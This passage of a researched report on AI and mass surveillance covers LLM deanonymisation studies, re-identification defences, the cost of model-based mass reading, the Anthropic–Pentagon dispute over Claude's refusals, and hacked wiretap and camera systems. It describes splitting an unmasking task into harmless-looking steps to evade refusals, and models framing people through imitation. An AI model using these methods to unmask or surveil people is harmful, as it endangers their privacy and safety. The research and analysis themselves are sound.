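Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models much less information. Each model received a single text and had to name the author without web search, a list of candidates or other samples of the author's writing. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, but one team member had helped run the conference and had access to them. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest general model, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

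The model could do this because it had learned from the reviewers' other writing. The researchers also tested models on Reddit comments posted after the models' training data ended. Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 31% of them. It was correct for 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum during the past year, but only 2% of comments by users who had not posted there. Its accuracy was 79% in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology.

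The models' stated confidence was also a fair guide to whether they were right. Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more for a quarter of the public texts, and it was right on 87% of those. An attacker could therefore keep only these answers and have a fairly reliable list.

Language models seem to identify writers more often from their subject matter than from their style. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of public reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17% of those who did not. In a small test on 34 papers, Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, could name one of the authors 12% of the time from five keywords about the topic, and 76% of the time from the full text. A clandestine pamphlet has no citations, but it may discuss a factory or village that only a few people know well, which could help identify its writer.

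People who have published little under their own names are fairly safe from this method for now. That probably includes most political organisers. But governments may have private writing that was not in the models' training data. A state that could read its citizens' emails under their real names would have writing samples from all of them, so encrypted messaging matters even to people who post anonymously.

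Desai and colleagues also asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users. The model knew 166 of the accounts well and could identify them from real comments. For 74 of these, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user it had imitated. If investigators relied on such tools, a forger could use a model to frame somebody. A real author could also claim that their own text was a forgery.

### Defences

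Removing names from a document is the usual way to make it anonymous. Wen and Li (2026) tested this and five other defences in *AgentDoxx*. They chose 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their real identities, and had a model write an imaginary interview with each, using facts from web pages the person had linked to. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best models, two of which anyone can download and run, identified 47% to 48% of the people with web search, and three models identified 15% to 28% without it.

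The researchers then applied the defences to 143 interviews in which at least one model had succeeded, and averaged the results of 12 versions of the attacking models.

| Defence | Share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Hide the names of people, places and organisations | 62% |
| Hide those names and reword the text | 46% |
| Reword the phrases most likely to identify the person | 48% |
| Delete those phrases | 35% |
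| Replace true details with false ones | 34% |
| Instruct the model to protect privacy | 22% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work, because an attacker can try several models. After the researchers hid the names, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. False details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right answer. False details can also make an interview useless to researchers. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a way of rewriting interviews that keeps more of the useful content than an earlier method while giving similar protection.

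The privacy instruction works only if whoever sets up the model includes it, and a police force would leave it out. Even with the instruction, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found pages naming the person in 62% of the interviews, although it never gave the name in its answer. A log of its searches would have identified many of the people whose names it withheld.

The people in the interviews were also easier to identify than most real targets. The interview details came from public web pages, so the answer was always online, and these people had chosen to be known.

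Rewording also makes authors harder to identify, but not reliably. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of private reviews, the share that Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon could attribute fell from about 41% to 15%. The drop was smaller for 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, which could attribute 94% of them before the rewording and about 81% afterwards. Deleting old posts does not help against models that have already been trained on them.

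Photographs can reveal where they were taken even after their GPS coordinates have been removed. In *GeoCloak*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on photographs from 576 cities in 108 countries, leaving out those dominated by famous landmarks. The models named the right city 41% of the time. The decisive clue was often small, such as a sign in Khmer script on the floor. The researchers built a program that finds such clues, edits them out and adds slight distortions, which cut the models' accuracy to 10%. Processing an image took a median of eight minutes and cost a median of 32 cents. The program has to know the true location to check whether it has succeeded, and it cannot protect photographs that are already online or that other people took.

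Companies that sell models could make them refuse to identify people, but the models rarely refuse. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models Desai and colleagues tested, though they refused fewer than 2% of the texts. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports that models usually reject only blunt requests to unmask an author. Lermen and colleagues doubt that better refusals would solve the problem, because an attacker can split the work into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless. They also suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of users' posts, but they did not test this.

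### What it costs to read ten million people's words

The experiments are about identifying people. A government that already knows who its citizens are may be more interested in what they say, and the cost of reading it is easy to estimate.

Companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. Suppose that a government has 2,000 tokens of text a day from each of 10 million people. That is about 1,500 English words, enough for a day's messages and a few short phone calls. The total is 20 billion tokens a day. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens of input for GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. At that price, the reading costs

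20,000 million tokens × $2 per million = $40,000 a day,

or $14.6 million a year. That is $1.46 for each person, and the total would pay for about 111 FBI agents at the salary that Bankston and Soltani used.

Human readers would cost 1,250 times as much as the model. At 250 words a minute, 1,500 words take six minutes, so reading everyone's text would take a million hours a day. That is a full day's work for 125,000 people and would cost $50 million a day at an FBI agent's $50 an hour.

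The same calculation applies to the Palestinian calls that Unit 8200 stored. If a two-minute call contains about 400 tokens, a million calls an hour would produce 9.6 billion tokens a day. Having a language model read the transcripts at $2 per million tokens would cost about $19,000 a day, whereas listening to the calls would take roughly 100,000 people.

The cost depends heavily on the model. Prices for the other models in this table come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and Libnanews' *Costs of AI*.

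| Model | Price per million tokens of input | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $2,000 | $730,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $40,000 | $14.6 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, if the customer can wait for results | $4 | $80,000 | $29.2 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $160,000 | $58.4 million |

Libnanews, citing Stanford's AI Index, notes that in November 2022 a model that could pass a modest general knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens. The same reading would then have cost $400,000 a day and produced much worse results.

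These figures cover only the input, and the omissions are large:

- **Output.** GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10 per million tokens of output, which includes the reasoning it does before it answers. If it produced 500 tokens about each person, that would add $50,000 a day, more than the reading itself.
- **Memory.** A model that sees only today's messages may not understand them. Giving it 20,000 tokens of each person's history every day would add $400,000. A short summary would be cheaper but would leave things out.
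- **Collection.** Somebody has to intercept the messages, transcribe the calls and store everything. Encrypted messages may be unobtainable without breaking into people's phones.
- **Checking.** If the model wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, that would make 10,000 people. Analysts who spent ten minutes on each would need 1,667 hours, which is a day's work for about 208 people and costs $83,000.
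- **Refusal.** A company might decline the work. The government could then run a freely downloadable model, but would have to buy or rent the computers.

Together these could easily multiply the $40,000 by ten or more. Even at $400,000 a day, the cost would be $146 million a year, which many governments could afford. But people are still needed to check false positives and make arrests. Checking a tiny share of false positives costs twice as much as reading everything, and none of these figures includes the cost of arrests.

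### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a political argument from the same change in costs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He observed that autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders allow, and that AI could remove this limit. A sufficiently powerful system, he wrote, could read and understand most electronic communication. It could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so openly, and detect groups of disloyal citizens before they grew.

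Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for their defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He thought they should never use mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens, and he did not think the American constitution was enough to prevent this. He wrote that the government could probably record every conversation in public places legally, but that people had not worried about this because nobody could sort through the recordings. AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He proposed new legislation, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He also included AI companies, one of which he heads, among the actors that might seize power.

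His argument about cost is sound, given the prices above. His claim that AI could find people who have never expressed their disagreement is more speculative. Inferring an opinion is a different task from identifying an author, which researchers can check against a known answer. Knowing everyone's opinion would also not solve the problem the Stasi faced in 1989, when protest depended on how many others each person needed to see before joining.

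### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already a military supplier when Amodei wrote this. It said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put a leading AI model on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it was one of four companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

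Anthropic asked for two exceptions. It did not want the Pentagon to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable and therefore dangerous to soldiers and civilians. It also objected to mass domestic surveillance, which it called "a violation of fundamental rights". On 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work but could not agree to the Pentagon's terms. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

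Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they said was already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. They later told a court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Both positions have a weakness. If the Pentagon did not intend to conduct mass surveillance, accepting the exception would have caused it little trouble beyond arguments about what counts as "mass". If the law is too weak, as Amodei argued, a clause in one company's contract is a poor substitute for a stronger law, because voters did not choose the company and the government can switch to another.

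On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that threaten national security. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. By 1 May the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies, but not Anthropic, on classified systems.

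### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI published parts of its contract, and the researcher who wrote the Windows on Theory post described what the company understood them to mean. According to him, the terms are as follows:

- The Pentagon will not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercially available information about people in the United States.
- The models will not direct lethal autonomous weapons.
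- OpenAI will not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, for the time being, and will announce any change.
- OpenAI can build in its own safeguards and send its own engineers to work with the military.

On surveillance, this is close to what Anthropic had asked for, and it explicitly covers purchased data. But the contract does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, and it does not apply to ICE or the FBI, which belong to other departments. The wording that OpenAI published in early March also prohibits only "intentional" domestic surveillance. Under Section 702, agencies have long collected Americans' messages as a by-product of monitoring foreigners, and they do not regard this as targeting Americans.

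The researcher argued that the safeguards do not have to be perfect, because mass surveillance involves so many requests that it should be noticeable. The cost calculation partly supports him, since reading ten million people's messages separately would take ten million requests a day. However, as he said of tax audits, a model handling one request cannot detect how many others there are. Someone would have to look at the whole pattern of use, and on a classified network only people with security clearance could do so. He wrote that it was too early to declare victory, and wanted AI companies to measure and report the risk of mass surveillance as they do the risk of biological weapons.

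### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

| | Federal district court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
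| Does the law require a bad motive by the supplier? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes, and therefore unconstitutional | No violation of free speech |
| Effect | Blocks that designation permanently | Lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its supply chain |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's action "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could stop using a product whose terms it disliked, but could not use the dispute to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business with military contractors.

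The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and deferred to the government on national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after installing it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge believed that this law also requires malicious intent.

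On that reasoning, almost any AI supplier could be a risk, because every company trains its own models and most models refuse some requests. Anthropic seems to have been treated differently because it had restricted military use in writing.

In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request on 20 October. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before the formal determination and found the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that companies would avoid adding safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for it. By mid-November the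 court had not reversed the ruling, so contractors who used Claude in Pentagon work still risked breaking their contracts. The courts have not decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for bulk analysis of Americans' data, because neither case raised the question.

### Why "lawful" settles little

American law mostly regulates how the government obtains information, and few rules limit how thoroughly an agency may study what it has lawfully obtained. Agencies can still buy location data without a warrant, and they do not need one to have a language model read the data. A promise to use a model only for lawful purposes therefore does not stop an agency from buying the records of ten million people and asking the model which of them attended a protest. The Privacy Act of 1974 does restrict what federal agencies may record about how Americans exercise their right to free speech, but it has exceptions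 for authorised law enforcement.

Governments also decide for themselves what is lawful until a court disagrees. The NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years, and its lawyers believed that the Patriot Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law, allowed it. USA Today reported the programme in 2006, and Edward Snowden, a contractor, confirmed it in 2013 by leaking classified documents. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a company supplying the agency with a model would have had no grounds to object during those years, and might not have known how the agency was using it.

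The Pentagon reasonably replies that Congress and the courts should fix bad laws, and that a company should not impose its own version through a contract. Amodei also wants Congress to act, but they disagree about what should happen in the meantime. The March 2026 bills to stop agencies from buying location data would settle part of the question for every supplier, including those that don't object to surveillance, and for downloadable models, which have no supplier that could object.

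### What is known of intelligence agencies' use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning operations and cyber operations, according to press reports that Harris and Cho cite. Those descriptions are too general to show whose records Claude was used to analyse. The Defense Intelligence Agency buys location data, and the Pentagon reportedly wanted to analyse commercial data that could include Americans' records. No public evidence shows that an American intelligence agency has used a language model to search through Americans' records in bulk. The lack of evidence is limited reassurance, since seven years passed between USA Today's report on the NSA's phone records programme and Snowden's proof of it.

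## Surveillance systems taken over by outsiders

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because it was a customer, but intruders use a system without its owner's permission, and the owner may not find out for years. The thief who breached Gravy Analytics copied files of location records, while other intruders have kept using phone networks and cameras that the owners were still running. Incidents in Greece, the United States, Mexico and Iran show how much outsiders can do with such access.

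### The Greek government's phones

The computers that connect phone calls usually include a wiretapping function. When police get a warrant, the phone company uses it to send them copies of the suspect's calls. Ericsson, the Swedish company that made Vodafone Greece's equipment, delivered the function in a software upgrade in early 2003. Vodafone had not paid for the option, and Greece had not yet issued rules for using it, so no one was lawfully using the function.

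Somebody used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to tap more than 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and senior members of his cabinet, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece*. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, cites testimony to the Greek parliament that the other targets included the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The network sent a copy of each call, with the phone's location information, to 14 prepaid phones, but nobody has found any recordings.

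The Greek government dated the start of the tapping to June 2004, two months before the Athens Olympics. Prevelakis and Spinellis found that the intruders registered their first phones that month but did not install their software until August. The tapping came to light by accident in January 2005, when a change the intruders made stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated and told Vodafone about the unauthorised software on 4 March, after the taps had run for about seven months.

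Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed on 8 March 2005, which probably warned the intruders before the police could locate their phones. The next day, relatives of Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning, found him hanged in his apartment. Nobody has established whether he knew about the taps. The Greek authorities failed to investigate his death adequately, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Inadequate investigation into the death of a phone operator employee* (2017). The prime minister learned of the taps on 10 March, the day the rules for lawful wiretaps took effect, and the public learned almost 11 months later. The communications privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million and later Ericsson €7.36 million, according to The Register's *Ericsson fined over Olympic phone tap scandal* (2007).

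No official inquiry has publicly established who the intruders were. In The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), an unnamed former US intelligence official blamed the NSA. He said that the Greek government had agreed to taps on suspected terrorists during the Olympics, and that the agency secretly switched the system back on afterwards. The NSA's former deputy director would neither confirm nor deny this. In 2015, a Greek magistrate issued a warrant for a CIA officer whose wife, according to a shop manager's testimony, had bought some of the phones. The former official's account conflicts with the government's statement that its officials' phones had been tapped since before the Games. If the rest of his account is right, the Greek government had given access to the agency that later tapped its prime minister.

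### Wiretap systems in American phone networks

A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American phone companies to be able to wiretap their customers, because the FBI feared that digital networks would make court-ordered taps impossible.

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several phone companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police and intelligence agencies had requested under court orders. Security researchers call the group Salt Typhoon. The press had named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen among the companies, according to The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians,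 wiretaps*. Chinese officials called the allegations disinformation, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The agencies described only the copying of data, so there is no public evidence that the hackers could start their own wiretaps. Copied data would still be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because a list of people under surveillance would show which of its agents the FBI suspected. A senior FBI official said in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the wiretap systems were only one of several targets. Removing those systems would not have protected the call records, which phone companies keep anyway.

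The FBI began investigating Salt Typhoon in about late spring 2024, but the group had been active since at least 2019 and had affected about 200 American organisations, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. The hackers may therefore have gone undetected for up to five years, though they may have reached the wiretap systems late in that period. In December 2024 the agencies still did not know whether the hackers had lost access. In August 2025, CISA and its partners warned that hackers were working to keep long-term access to networks around the world (CISA, 2025).

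The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the 1994 law requires phone companies to secure their networks. A new majority on the commission withdrew the ruling that November.

### A drug cartel and Mexico City's cameras

Mexico City's government runs a large network of street cameras for the police and emergency services. In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the former leader of the Sinaloa drug cartel, someone connected to the cartel told an agent that it had hired a hacker. The US Justice Department's inspector general reported this in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025).

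The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy and picked out an FBI official who worked there. He obtained a list of the official's calls and the phone's location. According to the FBI, he also followed the official through the city on the cameras and identified the people the official met. The case agent said the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and witnesses.

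The report is official, but much of the story comes from one informant and one agent, and the published version does not include the number of deaths or how long the hacker had access. It also does not establish that he broke into the phone itself. Reuters corrected the headline of *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) from "hacked phones" to "used phone data". The FBI apparently learned of the operation only because the informant came forward.

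The inspector general warned the FBI in December 2022 that its response to such threats was disjointed. The director then made the problem a top-level risk and set up a team from across the bureau, but the team's record of the FBI's weaknesses was a single page of generalities. All employees now take a 45-minute course every two years. Lawfare, a national security law site, says the FBI has been slow to learn and notes that American informants in Beirut had already been lost in 2011.

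### Tehran's traffic cameras

The Iranian state also uses Tehran's traffic cameras to identify and track protesters and opponents, according to The Week's *Israel spent years hacking Iran's traffic cameras to monitor Khamenei's movement* (2026). On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in the city. Two days later the *Financial Times* reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of the cameras years earlier and sent the encrypted pictures to servers in Israel. The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026) attributes this to two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

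One camera reportedly showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked. Berman relays in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* that Israeli software worked out the guards' routines from this and other data, and that the CIA had its own human intelligence on Khamenei. According to Lawfare, the cameras and the mobile phone networks, which Israel had also hacked, then helped confirm that a meeting at the compound was going ahead. Israel also made phones near the compound seem busy to stop callers from warning the guards, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel spent years hacking nearly every traffic camera in Tehran*.

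Michigan Public (2026) reported that a senior Israeli defence official separately said the hacked cameras had located Khamenei. This makes the central claim more credible, but the official was also unnamed, and Israel has a reason to exaggerate because Iranian leaders will find it harder to move around if they believe Israel sees through every camera in the capital.

### What the intruders lacked

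| System | Built for | Used by | What they learned | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece's wiretapping function | Police wiretaps under warrant | Unknown; a former US official blamed the NSA | Calls and locations of more than 100 phones | About seven months |
| US phone networks, including wiretap systems | Phone service and court-ordered wiretaps | Hackers whom US agencies link to China | Call records, some private communications, data collected under court orders | Up to five years |
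| Mexico City's cameras | Policing and emergencies | A cartel's hacker, according to the FBI | One official's movements and contacts | Unknown |
| Tehran's traffic cameras | Traffic and tracking opponents | Israel, according to unnamed sources | Guards' routines and the timing of a meeting | Years |

These cases only partly support the transfer claim. Outsiders used other people's infrastructure, and people died as a result in Mexico City and Tehran. But the intruders pursued specific targets, and none gained control of a population.

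The intruders in the Greek case tapped about one person in 110,000. If each of their 14 phones could take one call at a time, they could listen to at most 14 calls at once. To monitor the population, they would have needed far more capacity, and staff or software to interpret the calls.

The hackers in the American networks had records about many more people, and call records show who knows whom. A government could now use language models to search such records cheaply for the organisers of a movement. But the Chinese government has no police in American cities to arrest them. It could threaten emigrants through relatives in China, which would give it some power over a small part of the American population.

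The cartel had gunmen in Mexico City, so it could act on what it learned. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to control, because a few killings probably frightened other potential witnesses the hacker had never followed. But the hacker started from a known building and worked outwards from one official. To find every informant among the city's nine million residents, the cartel would have needed to identify the people on camera, which requires something like China's identity card database.

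Intruders also lose their access if they use it too openly. Vodafone removed the Greek taps four days after Ericsson's warning. If police used stolen records to arrest thousands of people, the owner of the records would soon wonder how the police had got them. Secret access therefore suits spying, or a single attack like the one on Khamenei, better than it suits controlling a population, which means using the records every day for years.

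An outsider who took over the system's owner as well as the system would not have this problem. An occupying army or coup leaders would get the cameras along with the population register, the technicians and perhaps the police. An intruder could also avoid it by passing records to a government that already had police on the ground. The four cases are weak evidence about either possibility, since no intruder in them tried either one.

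### The argument against built-in access

After the cartel story appeared, Schneier wrote in *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel* that "once you build a surveillance system, you can't control who will use it." He and 14 other computer scientists and security experts had argued this more fully in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper responded to proposals for "exceptional access", which would require companies to keep a way for police to read encrypted messages.

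A well-designed messaging system creates a new key for each conversation and deletes it afterwards, so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read earlier messages. Giving the police exceptional access means that somebody has to keep a way in. Suppose a company holds keys for 100 million users, and the police ask for the messages of 10,000 of them each year. The company is storing 99.99 million keys that nobody needs that year, and one successful thief could take all 100 million.

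Abelson and colleagues also argued that access features make systems more complicated and therefore give them more flaws. They asked which governments would get access, since a company that builds a way in for American police would find it hard to refuse the Chinese police.

The Greek case strongly supports them, because the intruders used a function designed for police in a network whose owner had not asked for it. *Government communication illegally wiretapped in Greece*, by the European digital rights group EDRi, notes that most telecom equipment has such a function. The American case supports them less, since the hackers also took records unrelated to wiretaps. The cameras in Mexico City and Tehran were not access points to encrypted data, but they do support Schneier's broader warning.

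Schneier's sentence is still too strong as a general rule. Phone networks all over the world have wiretapping functions, and outsiders are publicly known to have taken over only a few. The true number may be much higher, because the best-hidden takeovers never become public. The owner's precautions probably also matter, since Vodafone had a powerful function that it neither used nor monitored.

Police and intelligence services reply that without access they lose evidence that a judge has allowed them to collect. In 2014 James Comey, then the FBI's director, said the bureau wanted a front door with clear rules and court orders, not a back door. Before the Athens Olympics, held less than three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that the Greek services could intercept calls only within a short distance. A former US diplomat called this "terrifyingly primitive"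 from an American point of view in an investigation by the Greek newspaper *Kathimerini*, which Neos Kosmos republished.

Officials also argue that companies already manage dangerous keys safely. Rod Rosenstein, then the US deputy attorney general, pointed out in 2017 that companies control the keys to software updates and can recover customers' passwords. Two officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed in 2018 that a messaging company could secretly add the police to a conversation as an extra participant. The messages would stay encrypted, and nobody would have to keep a master key.

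These replies show that exceptional access can be designed carefully, but they do not remove the risk. Outsiders can inspect a software update because a company sends the same one to millions of customers, whereas police would use exceptional access every day and in secret. Under the GCHQ proposal, anyone who gained control of the feature could join any conversation, and the company would have to hide the extra participant from its users. Refusing exceptional access would certainly mean losing some evidence, but it would avoid a small, unknown chance of a very large theft.

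In response to Salt Typhoon, CISA told senior officials and politicians in December 2024 to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the phone company carrying the messages cannot read. The FBI, which had complained about such encryption for years, recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that a company can undo when a court orders it to.

### Reducing what an intruder can take

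The surest protection against intruders is not to keep the records or build in the wiretapping function. Without Ericsson's function, the intruders in Greece would have had to build their own. Google announced in December 2023 that it would store people's location history on their phones instead of its own servers. With that change, someone who breaks into Google can no longer copy everyone's movements, but the police also lose the kind of geofence search that led them to Okello Chatrie.

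Deleting records early helps most against a thief who copies a database once. If a plate camera network keeps records for seven days instead of 30, that thief gets 77% less. An intruder who stays for a year also collects new records as they come in, and so gets 372 days of records instead of 395, or 6% less. Early deletion would have made little difference in Tehran, where Israel reportedly watched for years, and none to the Greek taps, which copied calls as people made them.

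However, owners should keep records of who used the system. Vodafone kept some logs for only five days to leave space for billing data, and it destroyed visitors' sign-in books during the investigation under its routine six-month rule. An upgrade erased other access logs. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest keeping logs on a separate computer, out of an intruder's reach. They also warn that punishing phone companies too eagerly encourages them to hide break-ins. The regulator had already accused Vodafone of obstructing its inquiry, according to Pinsent Masons' *Vodafone fined 76m over Greek wiretap scandal*.

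Vodafone's network encrypted calls between the phone and the mast but not inside the network, where the intruders copied them. End-to-end encryption would have made the copies useless, though Prevelakis and Spinellis acknowledge that it would also have hindered lawful taps. Such encryption does not hide who called whom, or from where, so it would not have protected the American call records, and it does not protect people from street cameras.

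Keeping databases separate makes it harder to join their records. For example, the parking company and the pharmacy that both hold Novak's phone number could each replace it with a code that only that company can compute. Because the two codes would differ, a thief with both files could not use the number to connect her licence plate to her name. But the thief might still match records by time and place, as researchers did with phone trails, and a company that texts its customers has to keep their actual numbers somewhere.

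Keeping surveillance databases separate does little to protect a single important target, such as an FBI official or a supreme leader, but it does more to protect a whole population. In Mexico City, the phone company's system and the city's cameras were already separate, and the hacker could combine them himself because he had only one official to follow. Doing the same for nine million people would require an identifier common to both systems, or software that could match people without one.

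## Bostrom's proposal of monitoring everyone to prevent catastrophe

Keeping fewer records protects people from intruders, but it also gives the police less information about anyone planning an attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if some future technology let a handful of people destroy a civilisation, a government might have to monitor everyone to stop them, which would mean recording far more than any state does now.

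### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the nuclear bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have kept the secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing.

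The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when almost everyone condemns the act.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
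3. People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

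The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical, writing in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, since equally extreme scenarios would favour less government. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason not to rely on past data. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War and a former physics teacher, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and a chart of the damage done by explosives up to 1944 would have supported him. This example shows that a black ball could surprise us, but it is not evidence that one exists.

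### Why Bostrom turns to monitoring

The case for monitoring individuals applies to only some of the dangers that Bostrom describes.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | Would monitoring individuals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for small groups | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, and it may be the only general protection |
| Powerful states gain from using a destructive weapon | A nuclear first strike that the other side cannot answer | Probably not; stronger control at home might even make war worse |
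| Many people each do a little harm | Much more severe global warming | Seldom needed, because governments can penalise polluters afterwards |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | No, since nobody intends the harm |

Bostrom considers other responses to the first danger and finds them inadequate. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Governments cannot ban materials as common as glass, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die.

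Reducing the number of such people would also achieve little. Suppose a new technology lets an ordinary person kill between one million people and everyone alive, with every order of magnitude in between equally likely. That range covers about 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the number of would-be attackers halves the total damage, a shift of 0.3 powers of ten, so it prevents devastation in roughly 0.3 / 3.9, or 8%, of cases. Bostrom estimates 5% to 10%.

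He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon. In a world of 8.3 billion, one in a million is 8,300 people. If each tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99% of them, 83 cities would still be destroyed. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, police would have to miss no more than about one attacker in 79,000 to have a 90% chance of stopping them all, and no police force comes close to that rate.

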